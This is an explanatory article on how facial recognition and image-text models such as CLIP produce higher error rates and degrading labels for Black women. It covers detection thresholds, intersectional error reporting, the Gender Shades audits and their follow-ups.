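# Facial recognition and robots that fail Black women: how machine-learning bias arises, grows and can be reduced

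## How machines process faces and how their errors are measured

Facial recognition technology is a loose name for software that finds a face in a picture, describes it, or works out whose it is. Nearly all of it now uses machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to fit large numbers of example pictures instead of following rules that a person wrote. In several well-known tests, such software has made more mistakes on Black women than on any other group, and the kind of mistake varied. A camera may fail to find a woman's face, a photo app may label her as an animal, or a program may classify her as male. A police search may return her photograph as the match for a stranger, and a robot choosing among blocks with faces on them may pass over the one with hers.

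Reports often confuse these failures. CSIS's *How Does Facial Recognition Work?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, points out that many warnings about facial recognition are really about software that sorts faces by gender or age. Specialists make similar mistakes. Gendered Innovations' *Facial Recognition*, a Stanford case study on bias, classes Google Photos' labelling of darker-skinned people as gorillas as failed face detection, although the program's mistake was to attach the wrong label. The confusion matters in practice because software that is better at guessing gender does not help someone whom the police have wrongly matched.

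### Five tasks

*Facial Recognition Technologies* (Buolamwini, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2020), a primer for non-specialists, sorts the field by three questions: is there a face in the image, what kind of face is it, and whose face is it?

Face detection software checks whether a photo or video frame contains any faces and draws a box around each one it finds. It can miss a face or draw a box around part of the background. A misplaced box seldom harms anyone, but a missed face can exclude the person from every later step, because those steps only process the faces that were detected.

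Gender classification labels a single face "male" or "female" without comparing it with another picture or identifying the person. The 2018 Gender Shades audit tested this task. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a study for US security agencies, excluded it because it is not normally considered face recognition. When the software makes an error, it misdescribes a person, and the consequences depend on how the result is used. A shop counting its customers by sex gets a slightly wrong total, while a service that admits only women can turn a woman away.

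Verification compares two images to determine whether they show the same person. Phones use it to unlock, and border gates use it to check passports. A false negative, a failure to match two images of the same person, locks people out of their own phones or sends them to a staffed desk at the border. A false positive, a reported match between images of two different people, lets a stranger in, which on a phone harms the owner.

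Identification searches one image, the probe, against many stored images, the gallery, which might hold mugshots or driver's licence photos. The search may return nothing, one match, or a ranked list of candidates. A false negative means that the person is in the gallery but the search fails to return her. This can benefit her, as in an example from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests this software, of someone who was refused a visa and applies again under another name. A false positive, a match to the wrong person, can harm either the person in the probe image or someone in the gallery. A shop that checks customers against a watchlist may flag an innocent customer, while police who search with a crime-scene photo may match it to an innocent person in the gallery, who may not know that a search took place.

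An image-text model, by contrast, takes a picture and a list of phrases and returns the phrase it rates as the best match. These models are not built specifically for faces, and users can put any phrases on the list. When a model mislabels a person, it applies a description that someone else wrote, and a robot that relies on the label to decide what to pick up will act on the error.

### From a face to a similarity score

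Verification and identification use the same kind of system, which the National Academies divide into a detector, a feature extractor and a comparator. The detector crops the picture to the face, often straightens it, and shrinks it to a square, typically between 112 and 256 pixels a side, which is too small to show pores or single hairs.

The feature extractor is a neural network, a series of simple calculations arranged in layers. The first layer takes weighted averages of the pixels and produces a set of smaller images showing coarse patterns. A non-linear function then transforms these images, and many further layers repeat much the same process until the result is a list of numbers, which engineers call an embedding or a template. In the 1960s Woodrow Bledsoe's system compared faces by twenty measured distances, such as the width of the mouth, but the numbers in a modern embedding need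 not correspond to anything a person could name.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes the simplest way to train the network. Developers show it pairs of photos and adjust its parameters, usually tens of millions of them, to raise the similarity score when both photos show the same person and lower it when they show different people. After enough pairs, the network also produces useful embeddings for people who were not in the training set.

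One common way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, which scales each list so that its squares add up to 1, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but in an example with two, (0.6, 0.8) against (0.8, 0.6) gives 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, a close fit, while (0.6, 0.8) against (0.8, −0.6) gives 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

Two photos of the same person never score as identical, because light, expression and camera noise change. So the system's owner has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system reports a match. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) warns against reading the scores as probabilities. Some developers use a scale from 0 to 1 and others use one from 300 to 10,000, and a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that both photos show the same person.

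Raising the threshold reduces false positives but adds false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse. *Face Recognition*, a talk by NIST scientist Grother (2026), illustrates this with a search whose eight candidates score from 3.142 and 2.998 down to 0.016. At a threshold of 3.0, the system returns only the top candidate and would miss the right person if she ranked second. At a threshold of zero, it sends all eight to a human reviewer, and at least seven of them are wrong. Searches usually also have a setting for the number of top matches to return, according to Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025).

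Testers therefore give the two error rates together, since neither is very informative alone. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the best verification system in March 2026 failed to match mugshots of the same person about once in 500 attempts when its threshold was set to allow one false positive in a million.

A system normally applies one threshold to everybody because it cannot adjust the threshold to the person in the photo. If a network gives pairs of different Black women higher similarity scores than pairs of different white men, the same threshold will produce more false positives among Black women than among white men.

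### How an image-text model chooses a phrase

The best-known image-text model is OpenAI's CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pictures from the internet, each with its accompanying text. CLIP has one network for pictures and another for text, and both produce embeddings of the same length. Each training step used 32,768 pairs and pushed each picture's embedding towards that of its own text and away from those of the other 32,767 texts.

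To label a new picture, CLIP computes the cosine similarity between the picture and every phrase on the list. It multiplies each similarity by a scale factor, raises the constant *e* to that power, and divides each result by their total to get percentages that add up to 100%. If three phrases have similarities of 0.27, 0.25 and 0.22, and the scale factor is 100, the most that training allowed, the percentages are about 88%, 12% and 1%. A small difference in similarity therefore becomes a large difference in percentage, which can look like confidence. If a fourth phrase with a similarity of 0.30 is added to the list, it gets about 95%, and the phrase that had 88% drops below 5%.

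This procedure always assigns one of the listed phrases, even if every phrase fits badly or is an insult. Radford and colleagues showed how much the results depend on the list when they had CLIP sort face photos using race-and-gender labels together with three crime-related and four non-human ones. CLIP gave a crime-related or non-human label to 35.0% of the photos of children aged three to nine. When the researchers added the word "child" to the list, without changing the photos or the model, the figure fell to 4.3%.

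CLIP can also classify gender by scoring a photo against one phrase for each answer, and the cut-off between the two scores then matters as much as it does in matching. Alonso-Fernandez, Hernandez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) tested this on 11,299 photos in *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation*. On full faces, the best version was right 95.5% of the time. On crops showing only the eyes, it classified 98.8% of men correctly but 54.9% of women, mostly because the women's scores had shifted to the "male" side of zero. When the researchers moved the cut-off, accuracy became 82.5% for men and 87.6% for women. This reduced the gap from 44 percentage points to about 5 without any retraining, though part of the reduction came from lower accuracy for men. The scores for men and women still overlapped, so no cut-off could separate them completely. The results are broken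 down only by sex, so they don't show how accurate the model was for Black women.

### Error rates and the gaps between groups

The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the identification measure that bears most directly on wrongful accusation. It is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that still return at least one match at or above the threshold. NIST measures it by assembling a gallery and running searches for people who are not in it.

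FPIR grows with the gallery, because every stored face is another chance of a false match. In the simplest case, where all groups are equally easy to confuse, FPIR is the gallery size multiplied by the false positive rate of a single comparison, according to another NIST note. If one comparison in a million produces a false match, a gallery of 1,000 people gives an FPIR of 0.1%, and a gallery of 100,000 gives roughly 10%. FPIR also depends on who is in the gallery. NIST's own test gallery holds almost nine times as many women born in East Asia as women born in West Africa, so its figures for each group partly reflect that make-up, and NIST cautions against applying them to other galleries.

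An error gap is a difference in error rate between demographic groups. NIST prefers the term "demographic differential" to "bias", which has too many meanings. The gap can be stated as a difference or as a ratio, and the two can lead to different conclusions. For example, if a new version of a system cuts the error rate from 1% to 0.2% for white men and from 5% to 1% for Black women, the difference shrinks from 4 percentage points to 0.8, but the ratio is still five to one. The vendor could truthfully say that the gap had fallen by 80%, even though Black women's risk of an error relative to white men's had not changed.

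Which figure matters more depends on the use. The Federation of American Scientists grants that if a system errs once in a billion attempts for one group and twice for another, the ratio hardly matters. But it thinks it is too early to dismiss ratios. Most tests use good photographs, and a high ratio there may carry over to blurred surveillance images, where errors are common. Accurate systems also attract more use, and 10,000 searches at a 1% error rate produce 100 errors, twice as many as 1,000 searches at 5%. However, the error rate for a small group is an uncertain estimate, and dividing it by another uncertain estimate makes the ratio even less reliable.

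### Averages that hide Black women

Black women are an intersectional group, meaning one defined by two or more traits. The idea comes from law. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989) argued that US courts treated race and sex as separate categories and so overlooked people disadvantaged by both. In *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, five Black women challenged a seniority system. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and every Black woman it hired after 1970 later lost her job in a layoff based on seniority. The court let the women argue race discrimination or sex discrimination, but not a combination. It found no sex discrimination because General Motors had hired women in the earlier years, although those women were white.

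Crenshaw compared discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where a person can be hit from one direction or from several at once. Black women sometimes face the same discrimination as white women, sometimes the same as Black men, and sometimes a kind that is not the sum of the two.

The same blind spot can occur in a table of error rates. In this invented test of 1,000 people, each cell gives the number of errors:

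| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4 of 400 (1%) | 8 of 400 (2%) | 12 of 800 (1.5%) |
| Black | 3 of 150 (2%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 13 of 200 (6.5%) |
| Everyone | 7 of 550 (1.3%) | 18 of 450 (4%) | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) |

A tester who reported error rates only by race would give 6.5% for Black people, and one who reported only by sex would give 4% for women. Both figures are far below the 20% rate for Black women. Testing 250 people from each of the four groups would raise both averages, but only to 11% at the same error rates. The rate for Black women also can't be worked out from the rates for the other three groups. Being a woman adds one percentage point among white people and being Black adds one among men, which would suggest a rate of about 3% for Black women.

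Reporting results for Black women separately means relying on a smaller sample, which makes their error rate less certain. Ten errors among 50 people are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 33%. Crenshaw found a similar problem in court. In *Moore v Hughes Helicopters*, the judges would not let a Black woman represent all women, so she was left with statistics on Black women alone, who were too few to prove a pattern. A test has to include enough Black women to give a reliable estimate of their error rate.

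Error gaps are distinct from bias amplification, which occurs when a model's predictions link a group to a label more strongly than its training data did. If women are 60% of the people cooking in the training photos, and 75% of those whom the model labels as cooking in comparable new ones, the model has amplified the link. Error gaps are measured against the right answers for each group, not against the training data. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, object that the phrase "gender bias" conflates the two. A model can have either problem without the other. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) notes that predictions can be biased even when the model has amplified nothing, and a face matcher that assigns no labels can still confuse Black women with one another far more often than it confuses white men.

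## Faces not detected and people labelled as non-human

The claim that machines do not see Black women as human is based on two different failures. Sometimes a detector misses a face, and sometimes a model labels the person in a picture as an animal. The evidence for these failures comes from different systems, and less of it concerns Black women in particular than the claim suggests.

The best-known account of a missed face comes from Joy Buolamwini, the computer scientist who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group. In Masters of Scale's podcast interview *Dr. Joy Buolamwini wants AI to see everyone*, she describes trying, as an undergraduate at Georgia Tech, to get a robot called Simon to play peekaboo, which requires the robot to notice when a face appears. According to MIT Media Lab's *The digital activist taking human prejudice out of our machines*, a robot she used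 for a class in 2010 detected her roommate's light-skinned face but not her own, and the same thing happened in a Hong Kong laboratory the next year. In *When the Robot Doesn’t See Dark Skin*, Buolamwini recalls using her roommate's face to finish the assignment.

Buolamwini's white mask dates from her time as a graduate student at MIT, where she built a device that located the viewer's face in a mirror and displayed something over it, such as an animal or a person she admired. The project's website, Aspire Mirror, lists the ready-made face-tracking program Beyond Reality Face among the device's components. In *Fighting the “coded gaze”*, she says the software had difficulty detecting her face but easily detected the mask.

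The mask makes a good demonstration because she could put it on without changing the program or the camera. However, it does not isolate the effect of skin colour, since a mask is also rigid and evenly bright, with sharply outlined eyeholes. Nor can a few failures on one woman's face show how often such programs fail on other Black women.

### How a detector loses a face

*WIDER-FAIR* (Moussi, Ronval and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used family of detectors called YOLO ("You Only Look Once"). The program divides the picture into a grid. For each cell, a neural network proposes several boxes and scores each one for how likely it is to contain a face. Most of these boxes contain wall, sky or clothing, so the program discards every box that scores below a cut-off. If several of the remaining boxes cover the same face, it keeps the highest-scoring one.

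Suppose the cut-off is 0.5 and the best box around a woman's face scores 0.48. The program drops the box, and the next piece of software gets no record of the near miss. As with a matching threshold, lowering the cut-off reduces misses but can add false detections. At 0.3, the program would keep the box around her face, but also one around a lampshade that scored 0.35.

Dark skin in a badly exposed picture can lower the score because the network depends on patterns of light and shade, such as eye sockets that are darker than the cheeks below them. Cameras commonly record brightness from 0 to 255. If a bright window behind a student makes the camera darken the whole picture, a light-skinned student's cheeks and eye sockets might come out at 90 and 60, and a dark-skinned student's at 30 and 20. The ratio is the same, but the difference is 30 units on the lighter face and only 10 on the darker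 one, so random camera noise of a few units hides much more of the pattern on the darker face. A network trained on few such pictures will perform even worse on them.

This would fit the case of Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student at VU Amsterdam who had to take exams at home during the pandemic. The anti-cheating software repeatedly gave messages such as "room too dark" and "face not found", according to DutchNews' *Software algorithm may have discriminated student* (2022), and it worked when she shone a lamp directly on her face. The Dutch human rights institute at first found that the software might be discriminatory and gave the university ten weeks to prove otherwise. Ad Valvas' *VU didn’t discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint* reports that the final ruling cleared the university over its use of the software but found that it had discriminated in handling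 her complaint. The university's own statement, *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), describes the software finding as specific to this case, and the ruling did not establish that the program works equally well for everyone.

### How often detectors miss darker-skinned women

*Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (2022), a University of Louisville study, comes closer to showing how often faces go undetected. It examined the records of 357 students in four science courses who took exams with Respondus Monitor, a program that watches students through the webcam and flags suspicious events, such as a missing face, for the instructor. The researchers combined sex with skin tone instead of race because some race-and-sex groups were too small.

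On average, the program detected the faces of darker-skinned women for 78% of the exam and those of darker-skinned men for 81%. The figures were 92% for lighter-skinned women and 94% for lighter-skinned men. Skin tone therefore accounts for nearly all of the differences between the groups. The darker-skinned groups included only 24 women and 17 men, so the three-point difference between them could easily be due to chance.

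The difference in flags was larger. Darker-skinned women received 5.6 times as many as lighter-skinned women, although some of their flags came from interrupted internet connections. The researchers also watched the 298 videos still available and found no difference in signs of cheating by skin tone, race or sex. Twelve videos showed possible cheating, none of them by a Black student. Students with medium or darker skin were somewhat more often lit from behind or the side, but the direction of the light did not correlate with flags across the whole class.

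Bad lighting may thus be only part of the explanation. In a much larger experiment, *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022) made 75 damaged copies of each of 66,662 photos, adding blur, snow, digital noise and other defects at five levels of severity. They tested the copies on three commercial detectors, from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and three academic ones. In the one photo collection that recorded skin tone, all six performed worse on damaged photos of darker-skinned people than on those of lighter-skinned people. This was true for both women and men, though the gap was largest among men aged 19 to 45.

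The gap fell to zero in dimly lit pictures, though it should have widened if dim light were the main cause. The measure may partly explain this, because Dooley and colleagues compared the detector's result on each damaged copy with its result on the undamaged photo. A face that the detector had already missed in the original would not count as a loss. Their experiment therefore shows how easily damage to a photo disrupts detection, but it can't show how many dark-skinned faces a detector misses in a dim room to begin with.

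Recent tests show that the problem persists in some detectors. Moussi and colleagues had one person label the apparent ethnicity and sex of the faces in 16,256 pictures, about 71% of them white, and trained a YOLO detector several times, leaving out a different group each time. When they left out Asian or Indian faces, the detector found about 86% of Black people's faces and between 89% and 92% of everyone else's. When they left out Black faces, the figure for Black people fell to 83.5%. A face also counted as missed if the predicted box did not overlap the true one enough. In a separate comparison, the detector found 76% of women's faces and 73% of men's. Moussi and colleagues did not break down the results by ethnicity and sex together, so they give no rate for Black women.

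In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) compared face detectors across groups that combined gender and ancestry. They used 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, who gave their consent and reported their own pronouns and ancestry. The RetinaFace detector did worst on one group of men with African ancestry. MTCNN, another detector, did best on a group of women with African ancestry and worst on a group of European men. Both groups with African ancestry had type II skin on a scale from I (lightest) to VI, so these results provide little evidence about dark-skinned women. Across the detectors, women's faces were easier to find than men's. For RetinaFace, one reason was that bald heads made detection harder.

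MTCNN also did well in *FairDeFace* (2025), which compared five detectors and found that it detected nearly 100% of faces in every photo collection used. At that rate, detection can hardly differ between groups. But the detectors in these recent tests are freely available programs from 2020 or earlier, and their results may not apply to the software in a new phone or an exam product.

Darker-skinned people often fare worse in face detection, but women as a group often do as well as men or better. In the best-known tests of gender classification, by contrast, Black women had the highest error rate of any group. The Louisville study is the only one of these detection studies to give a rate for darker-skinned women, and it included only 24 students.

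### "Gorillas" and "primates"

Google released its Photos app in May 2015. The app sorted users' pictures into albums by content, and within weeks Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, found one of his albums labelled "gorillas". *Google dev apologizes after photos app tags black people as gorillas* (2015) reports that the album contained only pictures of him with a friend, a Black woman. He posted the evidence on Twitter and asked what sample images could have led to this. Yonatan Zunger, a senior Google engineer, replied within an hour and a half that it was "100 percent not okay" and promised a fix that evening. Google said it was "appalled and genuinely sorry", according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023).

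A 2018 *Wired* article preserved in the AI Incident Database says that Google responded to the incident by blocking "gorilla" from searches and image tags, and that "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" were blocked too. *Wired* also searched the app for "black woman" and got black-and-white photographs of women of any race. Eight years after the incident, The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) found that the block was still in effect and that Apple's photo app could not find gorillas either.

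A block of this kind prevents the insult but doesn't change the model. It also hides whether the model has improved, because the app never uses the label "gorilla", whatever the photo shows. The 2023 check shows that Google still did not want to risk the mistake, but not that a newer model would have made it.

In a similar case in 2021, Facebook automatically asked people who had watched a video showing Black men whether they wanted to keep seeing videos about "Primates". Facebook apologised and switched off the feature responsible. Of the two cases, only Google's is known to have involved a Black woman. Neither case came with a count of how many other people were affected.

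### Offering a model insulting labels

Researchers can measure such errors by giving an image-text model a list of labels that includes insults. Radford and colleagues used this method in the CLIP test where adding the word "child" changed the results. *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) reports further results from that test. For each of 10,000 face photos, the list contained four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan"), three crime labels ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person") and fourteen labels that each named a race and a gender.

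CLIP gave one of the non-human labels to 4.9% of all the faces. The rate was 14.4% for Black people, 7.6% for Indian people, 5.5% for white people and 0% for East Asian people. CLIP gave the crime labels most often to white faces, at 24.9%, compared with 16.4% for Black faces. It also gave them to men more often than to women, at 16.5% compared with 9.8%.

None of these figures is for Black women specifically. If half of the Black faces were women's, the rate for Black women could be anywhere from zero to about 29%, given the overall rate of 14.4%. The test supports the claim that CLIP dehumanised Black people more often than others, but it doesn't show whether CLIP did so more often to Black women or Black men.

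Later models of the same type gave people non-human labels much less often. *DataComp* (2023), a project that compares ways of selecting web data for training, repeated the test with its best models on two collections of face photos. The models gave a non-human label to at most 0.1% of any subgroup, so a high rate among Black women is unlikely. They still labelled a substantial share of people as criminals.

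In *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) asked what happens when developers train such a model on more of the web. They used portraits of 597 people who had stated their own race and gender, each wearing the same grey T-shirt against a white background. The labels were OpenAI's seven insults plus "human being", with no label for race or gender. They compared OpenAI's CLIP with two models of the same design and size, one trained on a public collection of 400 million captioned pictures and the other on a public collection of 2.3 billion.

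| Training data | All faces labelled "human being" | Black women labelled "criminal" | Black men labelled "criminal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 13.4% | 22.1% | 20.4% |
| LAION-400M, 400 million pairs | 18.6% | 21.2% | 14.0% |
| LAION-2B-en, 2.3 billion pairs | 9.4% | 41.3% | 77.4% |

This test reports race and sex together. With the larger public collection, the share of Black women labelled "criminal" nearly doubled, an increase of roughly twenty women in a group of about a hundred. The share of Black men given that label rose more than fivefold. The models mostly assigned "criminal" or "suspicious person" rather than the names of apes, so the experiment is evidence that they criminalised Black women, not that they classed them as animals.

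The rates for "human being" are very low for people of every race, and they depend heavily on which phrases are on the list. Hardly anyone captions a portrait "a photo of a human being", so the phrase is a weak match for any face. The invented example below shows how much the choice of phrases can matter. It gives each phrase a fixed similarity to one photo of a Black woman and converts these into percentages using CLIP's usual calculation, with a scale factor of 100.

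| Phrase | Similarity | Four labels | With "Black woman" added | Without the crime labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| human being | 0.190 | 8% | 0.2% | 95% |
| gorilla | 0.160 | 0.4% | under 0.1% | 5% |
| suspicious person | 0.205 | 35% | 1% | not offered |
| criminal | 0.210 | 57% | 2% | not offered |
| Black woman | 0.250 | not offered | 97% | not offered |

A tester who used the first list would record that the model had labelled her a criminal. The second list would give a correct description and the third "human being". The rates from Agarwal and colleagues and from Birhane and colleagues can't be compared directly, because only OpenAI's list included labels that described the people in the photos. The comparison between the LAION models is fairer, since both received the same photos and phrases.

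However, the training sets differed in more than size. Birhane and colleagues ran samples of the captions through a hate-speech detector, which flagged 0.298% of those from the smaller collection as hateful and 0.344% of those from the larger one. The larger collection also had a lower standard for how closely pictures had to match their captions. More data of the same quality might have had a different effect.

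A 2024 follow-up tested 14 models and found that moving to the bigger collection of web data had mixed effects. According to *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), the move raised the probability of labelling Black men "criminal" by 65% and Latino men by 69% for some large models, but lowered it for some smaller ones.

Models that write their own answers can produce insults without a list of labels to choose from. Xiang and colleagues showed photos to BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures. When they asked what a person's job was, it sometimes answered "prostitute", "drug dealer" or "thief", in patterns that followed stereotypes about pronouns and ancestry. When they asked what crime someone had committed, which nobody could tell from a portrait, it gave toxic replies more often for people with African or Asian ancestry, people with darker skin and men. These comparisons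 looked at one trait at a time, and BLIP-2 is several years older than the leading models of 2026, so its answers are weak evidence about how those models describe Black women.

### An ordinary error or a distinct harm

A detector that misses a woman's face has not classed her as an animal. It has no such category, and it would treat a white man's face in the same way if the score were too low. The harm comes from whatever depends on detection, such as an exam that will not start or a report that marks her as a possible cheat. A label harms her in another way, because it puts a description of her in front of anyone who opens the album. (The robot told to pack "the person block" did something different again, since it had to choose among several faces.)

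Both failures could be seen as ordinary errors. A Google spokesperson took roughly this view in 2018, telling *Wired* that image labelling was "still early" and "nowhere near perfect". The view has some support, since CLIP compares lists of numbers without any intent to insult, and it also gave non-human labels to some white people. On this view, the remedy is to measure the error rate for each group and reduce it.

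Birhane and colleagues object that these labels repeat an old insult. They trace comparisons between Black people and apes back to the thirteenth century and describe how such comparisons helped to justify slavery and colonialism. They note that Black women are still targets, citing, among others, Michelle Obama, who was called an "ape in heels", and the US congresswoman Maxine Waters, who has been compared to an orangutan. Agarwal and colleagues, who ran OpenAI's own test, also treated offensive labels as a distinct type of harm, which they called denigration.

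The two views conflict less than they seem to, because one is mainly about how the error arises and the other about what it does to people. A model can label a woman a gorilla through the same kind of calculation that leads it to label a muffin a dog, but the first mistake is far worse. The ordinary-error view also doesn't explain why the error rates are unequal. CLIP gave non-human labels to Black people more than two and a half times as often as to white people, and the test did not establish whether racist captions, poor coverage of Black faces or something else was responsible.

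An overall accuracy score counts labelling a person "gorilla" and labelling a person "chair" as one mistake each, although the first does more harm. Google's decision implied a very different weighting, because the company gave up the ability to find real gorillas in users' photos so that the app would not apply the word to a person again.

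## Errors in guessing gender from a face

Joy Buolamwini, the researcher with the white mask, also sent photos of herself to several commercial face-analysis programs. Some found no face, and the others consistently got her gender wrong, according to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) compared three companies' gender classifiers on lighter- and darker-skinned women and men to measure how often this happened to other people. Their results led to a public dispute with Amazon and to new versions of several products.

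### A new collection of test photos

The existing collections of test photos contained few dark-skinned women. IJB-A, a US government collection of 500 public figures, was 79.6% lighter-skinned and only 4.4% darker-skinned women, about 22 people. A program could have mislabelled all of them and still scored above 95%. Adience, a collection made for testing gender and age classifiers, was 86.2% lighter-skinned and 7.4% darker-skinned women.

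Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own collection, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. Governments publish these portraits under permissive licences, and each person's identity is known. They chose three African countries (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three Nordic ones (Iceland, Finland and Sweden) because women held a large share of the seats there and the two groups' populations are near opposite ends of the range of human skin colour. The collection contained 271 darker-skinned women, 318 darker-skinned men, 296 lighter-skinned women and 385 lighter-skinned men.

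The researchers recorded skin colour on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to assess the risk of sunburn and which runs from type I, the lightest, to type VI, the darkest. Three people, including both authors, labelled the portraits, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. Because a judgement from a photo can easily be one type out, the researchers grouped types I to III as "lighter" and types IV to VI as "darker". They labelled each politician female or male from the person's name, title and appearance.

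### What the 2018 audit found

In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company that makes Face++. The table shows the share of each group that each product mislabelled.

| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
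| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

IBM's product mislabelled about 94 of the 271 darker-skinned women and one of the 385 lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the collection but accounted for 61% to 72% of each product's errors. The overall accuracy figures, which ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%, did not show this disparity.

The error rate for darker-skinned women is much higher than one would predict from the other three groups. Adding the separate effects of sex and skin type gives about 19% for IBM's product, little more than half the actual rate, and about 6% for Face++, where the actual rate is 34.5%.

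The two groups' photos also differed in quality. Nearly all the darker-skinned women served in African parliaments and nearly all the lighter-skinned women in European ones, and the European portraits tended to be sharper and vary less in pose. Products that simply did worse on poorer photos would have produced much the same results.

Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and high-resolution, and the members of parliament had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's product made no errors there on men or lighter-skinned women, but it mislabelled 23.8% of darker-skinned women. Face++ mislabelled 36.0% of darker-skinned women, and IBM 33.1%. The comparison included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so their error rates of zero are imprecise. Even so, differences between countries' photos can't explain most of the gap.

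### Why one error in three is poor for a two-way choice

A gender classifier has only two possible answers, so random guessing would be right about half the time. An error rate of 35% is therefore poor, though it would be respectable for a program that had to pick one name out of a thousand. Compared with random guessing, IBM's product avoided less than a third of the errors on darker-skinned women and more than 99% of them on lighter-skinned men.

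For women with type VI skin, two of the products had error rates of 46.5% and 46.8%. MIT News comments that the programs might as well have been guessing at random, which is a fair description of the results for those women. The programs had still learned something about darker faces, as their error rates for women and men together show. If a program ignores the face, those two rates add up to 100%. Tossing a coin gets 50% of each group wrong, for example, and always answering "male" gets every woman wrong and no men. For darker-skinned people, the two rates added up to only 35% with Face++, 27% with Microsoft and 47% with IBM.

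Face++ could therefore distinguish darker-skinned women from darker-skinned men fairly well, but it answered "male" much too often. A misplaced cut-off can produce this pattern, as it did when CLIP classified people from their eyes alone. Buolamwini and Gebru criticised the companies for giving customers no way to adjust the cut-off. Microsoft and Face++ returned only the label "male" or "female", while IBM also returned a confidence score. IBM's scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but as low as about 0.75 for darker-skinned women.

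### The companies' new versions

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the three companies in December 2017, about seven weeks before the first press reports. Microsoft said it had "already taken steps" to improve accuracy (New York Times, 2018). IBM promised a new service that would be nearly ten times as accurate on darker-skinned women.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) tested the new versions on the same portraits in August 2018. They also tested products that the first audit had not covered, from Amazon and the small US company Kairos.

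| Product | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2018 | Gap between best and worst groups, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 31.4 points |

All three companies in the first audit released new versions within about six months of receiving the results. The new versions reduced errors most for darker-skinned women, who still had the highest error rate with every product. In August 2018, Amazon's product made no errors on lighter-skinned men, and the gap between its error rates for them and for darker-skinned women was about as large as the gaps for IBM's and Megvii's products had been a year earlier.

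These error rates exclude photos in which a product detected no face, so they may understate how often the products failed darker-skinned women.

IBM ran its own retest on a similar set of portraits and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, a tenth of the original rate, whereas Raji and Buolamwini found that the rate had only halved. The main difference was that IBM counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%. Suppose a program labels 83 women correctly and 17 wrongly. If 14 of the wrong answers and 6 of the right ones fall below the confidence limit, only 3 of the remaining 80 are wrong, and the error rate drops from 17% to under 4%. The program is no better at classifying faces, and 20 women now get no answer. That may suit a customer who can leave people unlabelled, but the two error rates aren't comparable.

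### Did publicly naming the products help?

Raji and Buolamwini argue that publishing the Gender Shades results led the companies it named to improve. A company that sees its competitors' results next to its own has a reason to catch up. By August 2018, the three named companies had much lower error rates for darker-skinned women than Amazon and Kairos. Microsoft and IBM both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions.

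The comparison can't settle the matter, though, because nobody had tested Amazon's or Kairos's product in 2017. Both might have improved just as much from a worse starting point. Some of the work also began before the audit came out. Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of IBM's Watson system, told MIT News that the company had spent eight or nine months on its new model and that the model was not specifically a response to the audit. It used a more balanced set of half a million training images and a different neural network.

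A later test, *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020), adds some support. It tested three products in October 2019 on 1,600 photos of 80 celebrities, twenty from each of the four groups. Microsoft's product classified gender correctly 99.94% of the time and Amazon's 99.75%, and for each the gap between the best and worst groups was half a percentage point or less. Clarifai's product, which had not been through a public audit, was 85.97% accurate overall and 19.1 percentage points less accurate on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

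Microsoft's improvement carried over to the celebrity test, which used different people and less formal pictures. This is some evidence that companies had not merely tuned their software to the parliamentary portraits, which anyone could download. But celebrities are an easy group in other ways, since a company may well have trained its software on photos of the same people.

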